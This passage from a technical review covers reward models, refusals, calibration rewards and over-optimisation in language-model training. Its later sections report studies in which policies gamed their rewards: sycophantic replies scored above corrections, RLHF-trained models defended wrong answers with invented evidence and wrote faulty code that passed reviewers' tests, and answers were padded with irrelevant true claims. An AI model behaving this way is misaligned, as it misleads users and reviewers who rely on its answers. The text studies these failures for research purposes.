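| Llama Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu | Tülu, with preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The scorer with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking answers, but it barely improved the policy it trained. A scorer 23 points lower on the benchmark worked far better for training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a scorer for PPO should come from the same model family as the policy and be trained on similar prompts. Excluding the three scorers trained on reversed preferences, the correlation between benchmark score and training result across the other 14 is −0.72. This doesn't show that accuracy does harm, because the five scorers with the wrong base model or the wrong data happened to have high scores, and among the nine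 well-matched ones the score made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues report a similar mismatch. Of three scorers they used to train one policy, ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score (66.5, against 65.6 and 62.9) but produced the weakest chatbot.

Neither experiment measured truthfulness separately. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) comes closer, because it compares several methods designed to make models more factual and scores the output of every method with each method's reward. The rewards disagreed with one another and with factuality benchmarks. The reward from one method, FLAME, ranked the original model's answers above those of the model FLAME had trained.

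### When the scorer doesn't know either

A reward model usually starts with the same knowledge and gaps as the language model it was built from. If the policy never learned when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra, a reward model built from the same language model never learned it either. It can still detect that an answer is garbled or contradicts itself, but it can't tell whether 1927 or 1913 is correct. The reward model is therefore weakest on the questions where the policy most needs correcting.

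What such a scorer does instead depends on its training data, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed. Their idea is that a model can't learn to predict the labels of examples it knows nothing about one by one, but it can still lower its loss on them as a group by making the best blind guess:

P_unf = the single prediction that minimises the total loss over all unfamiliar training examples

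A classifier of correctness tends to give every unfamiliar answer the average label of the unfamiliar answers in its training data. If 70% of those were correct, the unfamiliar answers "1927" and "1913" would both score about 0.7 and pass a release threshold of 0.5.

They tested this with scorers built from Llama 2 7B. For trivia questions, they measured unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers from the original model and counting the wrong ones. Half of the familiar training answers were correct. The unfamiliar answers were all correct in one scorer's training data and all wrong in the other's. As the test questions became less familiar, the first scorer's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the answer was correct.

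### Scoring the unfamiliar low

Kang and colleagues argue that scoring an unfamiliar false statement too high does more harm than scoring a true one too low, because training on the high score pushes the policy to make more such false statements. They therefore propose a "conservative" reward model, which gives low scores to unfamiliar statements.

A developer can build this kind of scorer without listing which facts the model has learned. The developer samples answers from the same pretrained model that the scorer will be built from, has them checked, and trains the scorer on the results. The model's answers on unfamiliar subjects are mostly made up, so the scorer learns to link unfamiliar material with low scores. For comparison, a standard reward model was built from the same Llama model but trained on answers by GPT-3.5. Those answers included correct statements of facts that Llama hadn't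 learned. The scorer couldn't verify them, so it learned to link unfamiliar material with high scores.

The task was to write biographies and summarise the plots of books and films. The team labelled the training answers with FActScore, a program that splits a text into separate facts and looks them up. An answer got 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Leaving a fact out scores 0, so including it raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. The team then trained the policy with PPO against each reward model. The table shows the average share of facts that were true.

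| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 47% | 45% |
| PPO with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| PPO with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The standard reward model scored answers on unfamiliar subjects far too high, and the conservative one did not. The policies trained with the two models stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative model stated far fewer false ones, mainly by saying less about what it didn't know. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show by Jim Henson, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets, which is still not quite right.

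Part of the improvement may come from a difference in training text. The conservative scorer learned from text written by the same model that served as the policy, while the standard scorer learned from text written by GPT-3.5. Malik and colleagues found that matching the scorer's training text to the policy helps in training even when nobody is trying to make the scorer cautious. FActScore also labelled the training answers as well as measuring the result, so a policy that learned to exploit FActScore's errors would appear more truthful than it was.

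A conservative scorer also gives low scores to correct answers it doesn't recognise. That does little damage if the policy has the same gaps in knowledge, because those answers would only have been guesses. But if the policy is the larger model, the scorer will train it to refuse questions it could have answered correctly. GopherCite's scorer was also much smaller than its policy, but it could check each answer against a quote.

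### Memory, reasoning and checking

An ordinary reward model scores an answer in a single pass using the knowledge stored in its parameters, so a larger model should do better on facts. Malik and colleagues found this with Llama models trained on the same preference data, where factuality rose from 74.3% at 8 billion parameters to 81.3% at 70 billion.

Reasoning before giving a verdict seems to help much less with facts than with mathematics, because a scorer can work through a calculation but can't deduce a date it never learned. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, had the best mathematics score of the 21 leading scorers (89.8%) but was slightly below the median on factuality (75.5%). Yue and colleagues tested four smaller reward models trained to reason, which scored between 36% and 55% on factuality. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 77% in mathematics and 55%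 on factuality.

A scorer that looks facts up doesn't have to remember them. FActScore works this way, but calling it for every answer during reinforcement learning would have been too slow and expensive, so Kang and colleagues used it to label data for their reward models instead.

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives its scorer the documents behind each answer and has it check one sentence at a time. The scorer first judges whether the sentence is faithful to the documents, then writes brief reasoning, and finally judges whether the sentence is correct. The separate steps are meant to catch the supported but false answers that GopherCite's scorer let through. In the paper's example, a document gives 1949 as the publication year of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and an answer says that Orwell wrote it in 1949. The answer seems to fit the document, but Orwell wrote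 the book in 1948.

The training data came from Chinese queries to Tencent's search engine. One group of annotators marked whether each sentence matched the documents. Other annotators then used the web and reference works to judge whether the sentence was true, and wrote down their reasons. The scorer can't look anything up, so when a document is wrong, it can catch the error only from what it learned in training. This design therefore only partly solves the problem of missing knowledge.

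The annotators marked 86.86% of the answers correct, so a scorer that approved every answer would be almost 87% accurate. Because this makes accuracy useless as a measure, Ma and colleagues report an F1 score for incorrect sentences, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms. They also report how often the scorer picks out the worst of several answers to a question.

| Scorer | F1 on incorrect sentences | Worst answer found |
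|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| A verdict for each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Faithfulness, reasoning, then correctness | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Most of the gain in F1 comes from judging sentences separately, though the comparison is a little unfair to the first scorer because its single score was applied to every sentence. Adding the faithfulness and reasoning steps brought a smaller improvement. Even the best version is a weak detector. Its F1 of 0.345 could mean that it finds about a third of the incorrect sentences and that only about a third of the sentences it flags are incorrect. If 13% of the sentences were incorrect, flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 0.23.

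The imbalance also interfered with training. When Ma and colleagues followed supervised training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts, the scorer became worse at finding incorrect sentences, because calling a sentence correct was nearly always the safe choice. Rewarding faithfulness judgements as well did not fix this. The scorer beat the supervised version on both measures only after the researchers added a reward for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one.

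The scorer was weak, but it still helped train a policy. Ma and colleagues combined it with a second model that scored usefulness, and reported gains of up to 30.3% in correctness and 35% in usefulness.

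## Can a reward model tell a warranted refusal from an unwarranted one?

A scorer can check "1927" against what it learned about Canberra in training, but "I don't know" contains no claim to check. The refusal is warranted if it comes from the policy in the Canberra example, which gets the year right one time in four, but unwarranted if it comes from a policy that gets the year right nine times in ten. The scorer receives only the question and the refusal, so to tell these cases apart it has to estimate what the policy would have answered.

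Pairwise training makes this harder because it doesn't put scores for different questions on a common scale, whether the responses are answers or refusals. If "I don't know" scores higher on the Canberra question than on the prime minister question, the refusal isn't necessarily better justified.

Xu and colleagues tested how well their reward models could tell warranted refusals from unwarranted ones. They checked whether the scorer ranked the correct answer above a refusal on arithmetic questions the policy always got right, and a refusal above the wrong answer on questions the policy always got wrong. A scorer trained only on general helpfulness data ranked 73.9% of the first type of pair correctly and 49.9% of the second. After training on pairs that included refusals, it ranked 88.4% and 84.7% correctly.

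These percentages have to be read together, because a scorer that always preferred the answer would get 100% and 0%. A scorer that couldn't distinguish the cases would average a total of 100, however often it favoured refusals. The extra training raised the total from 124 to 173 on arithmetic, but only from 122 to 136 on the GSM8K school problems. Much of the apparent improvement in recognising warranted refusals on GSM8K therefore came from a general shift towards favouring refusals.

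Every pair in this test contains an answer as well as a refusal, so a scorer could pass by giving all refusals the same middling score and recognising which answers are right. That may be enough for training, since the ternary reward also gives every refusal the same value, and the policy learns from its errors when to refuse. But the refusal score has to fall between the scores of correct and wrong answers.

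### Refusals that should have been answers

Precision and recall measure how well a model refuses. Precision is the share of its refusals that are warranted, and recall is the share of questions warranting a refusal that it refuses. Calculating either requires knowing what the model would have said if it had answered, but when the model refuses, there is no answer to check.

Evaluators can ask the question again with a prompt that discourages refusing. However, Xu and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy, and so what it appears to know, can change dramatically with the prompt. Their TriviaQA results show the difficulty. They ran Llama 2 with no system prompt and then with the cautious one that Meta published for it:

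| | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 58.9% | 38.8% | 2.3% |
| Cautious system prompt | 42.4% | 36.3% | 21.3% |

With the cautious prompt, refusals rose by 19 percentage points, while correct answers fell by 16.5 and wrong ones by only 2.5. If the prompt's only effect was to turn answers into refusals, 87% of the extra refusals replaced correct answers. But it may also have turned some correct answers into wrong ones, and the totals don't show how many.

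### Scorers that dislike doubt

Reward models trained on preference data can score an honest "I'm not sure" too low. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" To isolate the effect of wording, they paired the questions with common openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

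Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording means a rater would prefer the plain version 99.7% of the time. The people whose judgements trained the scorer had a much weaker preference. In four of the scorer's training datasets, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

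Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the raters were biased against uncertainty, not in favour of confidence. Some of that bias may be reasonable, because writers tend to hedge when they know less, and the counts don't control for the accuracy of the texts.

A policy that learns to avoid hedging removes a signal people use to decide whether to check an answer. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, participants relied on almost 90% of both emphatic and plain answers, and chose to look up about 90% of hedged ones. They read an answer with no stated doubt as a confident one.

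Misplaced confidence also harmed participants' later choices more than misplaced doubt did. One group of 25 participants saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and another group of 25 saw five needlessly hedged correct ones. For the remaining 30 questions, both groups saw hedges on all the wrong answers and none of the correct ones. The first group made the right choice 86% of the time, and the second 98%.

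Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias towards confidence stated as a number. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to pairs of responses from the original RewardBench, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this number, the scorers consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, whether the response was good or bad.

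One of these scorers was ArmoRM, an open reward model built on Llama 3. It ranked most of the original pairs correctly, but it was much less reliable when the better response had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score. A policy trained with such a scorer can raise its reward by claiming more confidence without improving its answers.

Both tests used hedges or confidence numbers, not outright refusals. The evidence on refusals comes from Xu and colleagues, whose helpfulness-trained scorer usually ranked a wrong GSM8K answer above a refusal.

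### What the public benchmarks leave out

RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and PPE Correctness have no category for honest refusals. RewardBench 2 rewards refusals only in its safety questions. AbstentionBench contains questions that warrant an honest refusal, but it tests language models, not the scorers used to train them. The closest test for scorers is Franzone and colleagues' set of legal pairs, which covers only one narrow subject.

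A high score on any of the three general benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a reward model scores "I don't know" sensibly. The 2024 experiments also don't show whether the leading reward models of 2025 and 2026 still penalise expressions of doubt. However, older reward models are still in use. Wang and colleagues, for example, used ArmoRM in a 2026 experiment.

A developer can repeat Leng and colleagues' test on a new scorer without any correctness labels, because the two copies contain the same answer. Testing refusals takes more work, because the developer has to sample the policy on each question, then check that the refusal scores higher than wrong answers on questions the policy usually gets wrong and lower than correct answers on questions it usually gets right.

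### Refusals that earn too much

A scorer can also overrate refusals. TruthfulQA counts a response as true if it makes no false claim, so a model that answered every question with "I have no comment" would get a perfect score for truth. The benchmark therefore rates informativeness separately, using one trained model to judge truth and another to judge informativeness. Using only the truth judge as a reward would reward the policy for refusing to answer.

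Xu and colleagues follow the same convention in their measure of truthfulness, which counts every refusal as truthful. On TriviaQA, the cautious prompt raised this measure from 61.2% to 63.7%, even though correct answers fell by 16.5 points. Their combined reliability score is meant to prevent this:

reliability = answer rate × truthfulness + (1 − answer rate) × accuracy

If c is the share of questions answered correctly and r the share refused, the formula simplifies to c + r(1 − r). Refusing everything scores 0, as it should. But the credit for refusals depends only on how many there are, and peaks when the model refuses half the questions. The original Llama model scored 26.2 on GSM8K. Refusing half of the problems at random would have raised its score to about 37, not far below the 41.5 that Xu and colleagues achieved by training it to refuse.

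Judges must also decide what counts as a refusal. "Probably 1913, but I'm not sure" expresses doubt but still gives a wrong year. "It was some time in the early twentieth century" is true but doesn't answer the question. If an LLM judge treats such replies as refusals, the policy can avoid the penalty for errors by being vague. People also disagree about such wording. Zhou and colleagues found phrases between certainty and doubt that some participants relied on and others didn't.

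### Adjusting the reward for stated confidence

One way to remove the bias against doubt is to have the policy state its confidence and then reward it for choosing a suitable number. Leng and colleagues tried this in two ways, neither of which needs reference answers. The first retrains the reward model on four versions of each preference pair, with high and low confidence attached to both the good and the bad response:

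loss = −ln σ( r(good, high) − r(good, low) ) − ln σ( r(bad, low) − r(bad, high) )

This teaches the scorer to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining text and then adjusts the score:

reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence here runs from 0 to 1, and the running average tracks the scores of recent responses. Suppose that average is 0.5. The scores from the Canberra example then become:

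| Answer | Score without confidence | Reward at confidence 0.9 | Reward at confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1927." | 1.6 | 2.48 | 0.72 |
| The 1913 answer | 0.9 | 1.22 | 0.58 |
| "1988." | −0.7 | −1.66 | 0.26 |

The policy now gets a much lower reward for claiming high confidence in "1988" than for admitting doubt. But the 1913 answer also gets a higher reward when the policy is confident, because the reward model scores that answer above average. Both methods correct the reward model's bias toward confident wording, but they can't correct its factual mistakes because they still rely on its scores to determine which answers are good.

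The adjustment is also linear in confidence. A policy that maximises this reward should therefore state full confidence whenever it expects an above-average score and zero confidence when it expects a below-average one. A stated confidence of 0.25 is never the single best choice, even for a policy that is right a quarter of the time.

Both methods improved calibration. Leng and colleagues report expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by stated confidence. On GSM8K, retraining the reward model cut this error by 6.44 percentage points for a Llama 3 policy, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. As with recalibration, a lower error doesn't necessarily mean the policy is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

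### Rewarding accurate confidence

A proper scoring rule is a scoring formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added it to the usual reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR, has the policy give an answer and a confidence q, and pays:

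reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy in the Canberra example is right a quarter of the time, so it can expect these rewards:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Stating the honest confidence, 0.25, earns the highest average reward. The first and last rows also match the ternary reward. Stating zero confidence earns 0, like a refusal, and stating complete confidence earns 1 or −1, like an ordinary answer. RLCR also assigns rewards to the confidence levels in between.

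The correctness term matters as much as the Brier score. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt at the Canberra question would earn −0.1875 on average, but the policy could earn a perfect 0 by giving an obviously false year with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that rewards based only on calibration can encourage such deliberate errors. They prove that under their combined reward, a policy earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

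The proof doesn't extend to every proper scoring rule. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the honest attempt would score about −0.31 on average, so the deliberately false answer would again score higher. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the single point for being correct.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the policy often lacked evidence. They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone and with a separate classifier that estimated whether the correctness-trained policy's answers were right. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

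| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets | Right answer given higher confidence than wrong one, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 58% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 68% |

After training on correctness alone, the policy's stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance on the other datasets. RLCR did better than the classifier on those datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. But when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, the classifier did better on mathematics tests, giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR.

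A calibration error of 0.21 is also large for a system that releases only answers above a confidence threshold. A developer who set the threshold at 0.75 could not assume that three quarters of the released answers would be right on a new kind of question. On unfamiliar datasets, the policy's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

### One reward for every threshold

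Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same formula from their threshold-based reward, which pays 2t − 1 for a refusal at the user's threshold t and the usual 1 or −1 for an answer. The policy always writes an answer and states a confidence p, and the system withholds the answer if p is below t. For a given p, the system therefore answers at every threshold up to p and refuses at every higher one. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives:

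- 2p − p² if the answer is right
- −p² if the answer is wrong

With p = 0.25, these are 0.4375 and −0.0625, as in the table for RLCR. The Brier-type reward therefore encourages the policy to refuse sensibly at every threshold, assuming that all thresholds are equally likely. A developer who expects mostly cautious users can give high thresholds more weight and derive a different formula.

Wu and colleagues had first tried putting the threshold in the prompt and varying it during training. The policy refused about equally often at every threshold, and it refused too much even when the prompt set the penalty for errors at zero. Terven and colleagues later found similar insensitivity in policies trained on trivia.

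If the policy writes an answer every time, evaluators can also count unwarranted refusals by checking how many of the withheld answers were right. Wu and colleagues say that at any threshold t, the share of withheld answers that were correct should be below t. A system that withheld answers scored below 0.75 would fail if 80% of them were right.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and measured how much withholding answers improved the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, averaged over all thresholds. On the difficult BeyondAIME problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for Qwen3-4B and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose 2.2-fold for Qwen3-4B and 1.2-fold for GPT-5. The measure compares each model with its own performance when it answers everything, so it reflects how well the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones rather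 than how many it gets right.

The 4-billion-parameter model also matched Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on calibration error for SimpleQA's factual questions, although it was trained only on mathematics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that gets most questions wrong can be well calibrated by stating low confidence every time, which would give the system no basis for choosing which answers to release.

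Both methods need a reference answer for every training question, which a preference-trained scorer doesn't have. Wu and colleagues also tested the network that PPO trains to predict the policy's reward, and found that it gave a strong estimate of confidence. This network is also a learned scorer, but it learns from checked answers and is updated along with the policy.

### Checking the reason for a refusal

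A refusal becomes easier to judge if the policy has to explain it. "I don't know, because parliament never moved to Perth" makes a claim that a scorer can check. The reward in *Abstain-R1* depends on whether the question has an answer:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" without a correct explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
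| "I don't know" with a correct explanation | −1 | 1 |

A program checks for the exact words "I don't know" in a set format, so vague wording can't pass as a refusal. A separate 3-billion-parameter language model then compares the explanation with a reference explanation. The team chose a strict model to make it harder for the policy to get the extra 0.7 with a loosely related reason.

A correct explanation makes refusing worthwhile in more cases. Suppose a policy is unsure whether a question has an answer, and has a 25% chance of answering correctly if it has one. A bare refusal is the better choice only if the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 81%. If the policy is sure to explain the problem correctly, that threshold falls to 56%.

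However, the reward doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance. On answerable questions, a refusal scores lower than a wrong answer, so a model always scores higher by guessing. The Canberra question has an answer, so "I don't know" would score −1, although Chow's rule with equal stakes calls for a refusal. A refusal counts as warranted here only when the question has no answer, not when it has one that the policy is unlikely to know.

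After supervised training and reinforcement learning with this reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 68.1% of the unanswerable questions in the team's own test, up from 9.4%, and 20.4% of the answerable ones, up from 18.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the explanation correct in 80.9% of the warranted refusals.

It helps to check the reason for a refusal, because two other models in the same test refused unanswerable questions at similar rates but differed widely in how often they explained the problem correctly. An untrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters refused 47.2% of the questions and gave a correct explanation in only 4.9% of those refusals. DeepSeek-R1 refused 52.2% and gave a correct explanation in 89.1% of its refusals.

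The reward for explanations accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Without it, the trained model still refused with a correct explanation on 50.2% of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the full method. Without the supervised examples, the figure was 8.5%. The model apparently learned to explain its refusals mostly by copying the supervised examples, and the reward then refined the explanations.

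The penalty for refusing answerable questions had a larger effect. When the team removed it, the model refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones. The penalty requires a label for whether each question is answerable, and the explanation check requires a written reference for what is missing, but a scorer trained only on preferences has neither.

Even with these labels, the share of refusals that are warranted depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. At the trained model's refusal rates, 77% of its refusals would be warranted if half of the questions were unanswerable, but only 27% if one in ten were.

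## How can an answer score as true without being true?

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour answers with high scores, including answers the scorer has rated highly by mistake. If a developer optimises for the score too strongly, the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### Choosing the highest score also chooses the largest errors

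A score is partly quality and partly error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple case in which the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution. For every extra point of score, average quality then rises by:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. A higher score would still predict a somewhat better answer, so quality would never fall as scores rose. In the experiments quality did fall, so the errors can't all have been random noise of this kind.

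Measuring the fall with human raters would have cost too much, so the team used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new and original policies. For best-of-N, the formula is:

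KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

With N = 64, this is 4.159 − 0.984 = 3.175. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score rose and fell along these curves:

- best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the scorer's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at N = 64, the gain would not disappear until about N = 890,000, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

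Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, and repeating the same data four times didn't help. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, with no better quality at a given distance from the original policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

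The gold model was itself trained on human preferences, so the experiment measures how far a policy drifts from preference, not from truth.

Later work found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

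### Answers that agree with the user

Agreement can mislead a scorer just as confident wording can. Suppose a user asks when Australia's parliament first sat in Canberra and adds, "I think it was 1913." A rater who doesn't know the date may prefer a reply that wrongly confirms 1913, and a reward model trained on such choices will learn to score such replies higher. Telling users what they already believe at the expense of the truth is called sycophancy.

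*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of responses that Anthropic had collected from raters. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and a statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful responses.

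The team then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the scores of sycophantic and truthful replies. The sycophantic reply scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had made the test severe by using another reward model to pick each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts.

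Picking the highest-scoring reply from many samples did not reliably remove sycophancy. The researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception and selected the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always prefers truthful replies. So in roughly half of these cases, a truthful reply was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

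However, optimising against this reward model didn't make every kind of sycophancy worse. With an ordinary policy, best-of-N made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to repeat mistakes and to praise work that the user liked. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so preference training can't be the only cause.

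*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Anthropic's data and two other preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses validated the user somewhat more on average than rejected ones, but the two often tied, and the largest differences often came where agreeing was appropriate. Raters therefore don't reward flattery everywhere, so a developer has to check whether they reward it on the kinds of questions where users tend to be wrong.

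### Wrong answers that persuade people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether human reviewers notice when a policy trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits a reward model's errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model questions about long passages, each with two possible answers, and had it choose one and argue for it. They trained the model with PPO against two reward models, one learned from general chatbot preferences and one from people's judgements of such arguments.

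They also trained a model to write programs. In a pilot study, reviewers had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. Changes in the table are in percentage points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

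| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Change in wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | +23.5 |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | +24.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 |

The models' actual correctness hardly changed. After one model was trained on judgements of arguments, reviewers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. That model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the reviewers' tests.

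The question-answering model had no option to say "I don't know". A small model that couldn't improve its answers could still improve its arguments, which may partly explain why the model became so much more persuasive. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether rewarding honest refusals would have changed this. More time or better tools might also have helped the reviewers.

A known detection method that reads a model's internal activations had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to produce it. On these models, whose errors arose from ordinary training, it did no better than chance. A policy can therefore learn to mislead without producing the internal signal associated with deliberate deception.

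### Counting true claims

Checking each claim against outside evidence should leave less room for persuasion. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first circulated in 2025, used such a check as a training reward. Their scorer, VeriScore, works like FActScore but checks the claims against web search results. If T is the number of claims and F the number supported, the reward is:

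F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with different combinations of these terms and averaged the results over six tests of long answers. The last column shows how GPT-4o rated each answer against the one the model gave before this training.

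| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the most accurate claims produced the least preferred answers, because the policy had learned to add correct general statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version called him an immigration attorney, said details weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

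Chen and colleagues chose precision and relevance terms for their main model and claimed a 23.1-point rise in precision. But the relevance term can add at most 0.1, and adding irrelevant facts can often raise the precision term by more. An answer with five supported claims out of ten scores 5/11, or 0.45, on precision. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 15/21, or 0.71, so the padded answer scores higher even if it loses the relevance bonus.

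The same formula discourages a plain refusal. "I don't know" contains no claims, so it scores 0 on the first term, but adding a page of unrelated facts can raise that score to nearly 1.

### Five methods put to the same test

Published gains are hard to compare because each team chooses its own model, test and judge. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, from October 2026, reproduces five methods in their original set-ups and then trains all of them on one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

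- FLAME uses DPO on pairs of responses ranked by the share of their claims that are true.
- FactAlign trains on labels that mark whole responses and individual sentences as desirable or not.
- KnowRL combines rewards for correct answers and refusals with a check of the facts in the model's reasoning.
- FactGRPO is the study's name for Chen and colleagues' method.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds the estimate to the prompt and trains with PPO.

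The table shows the main results, with the percentage of wrong SimpleQA answers calculated from the other two outcomes. The last column counts a claim only if it is both supported and relevant.

| Method | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA correct | Claims per biography | Biography claims supported and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
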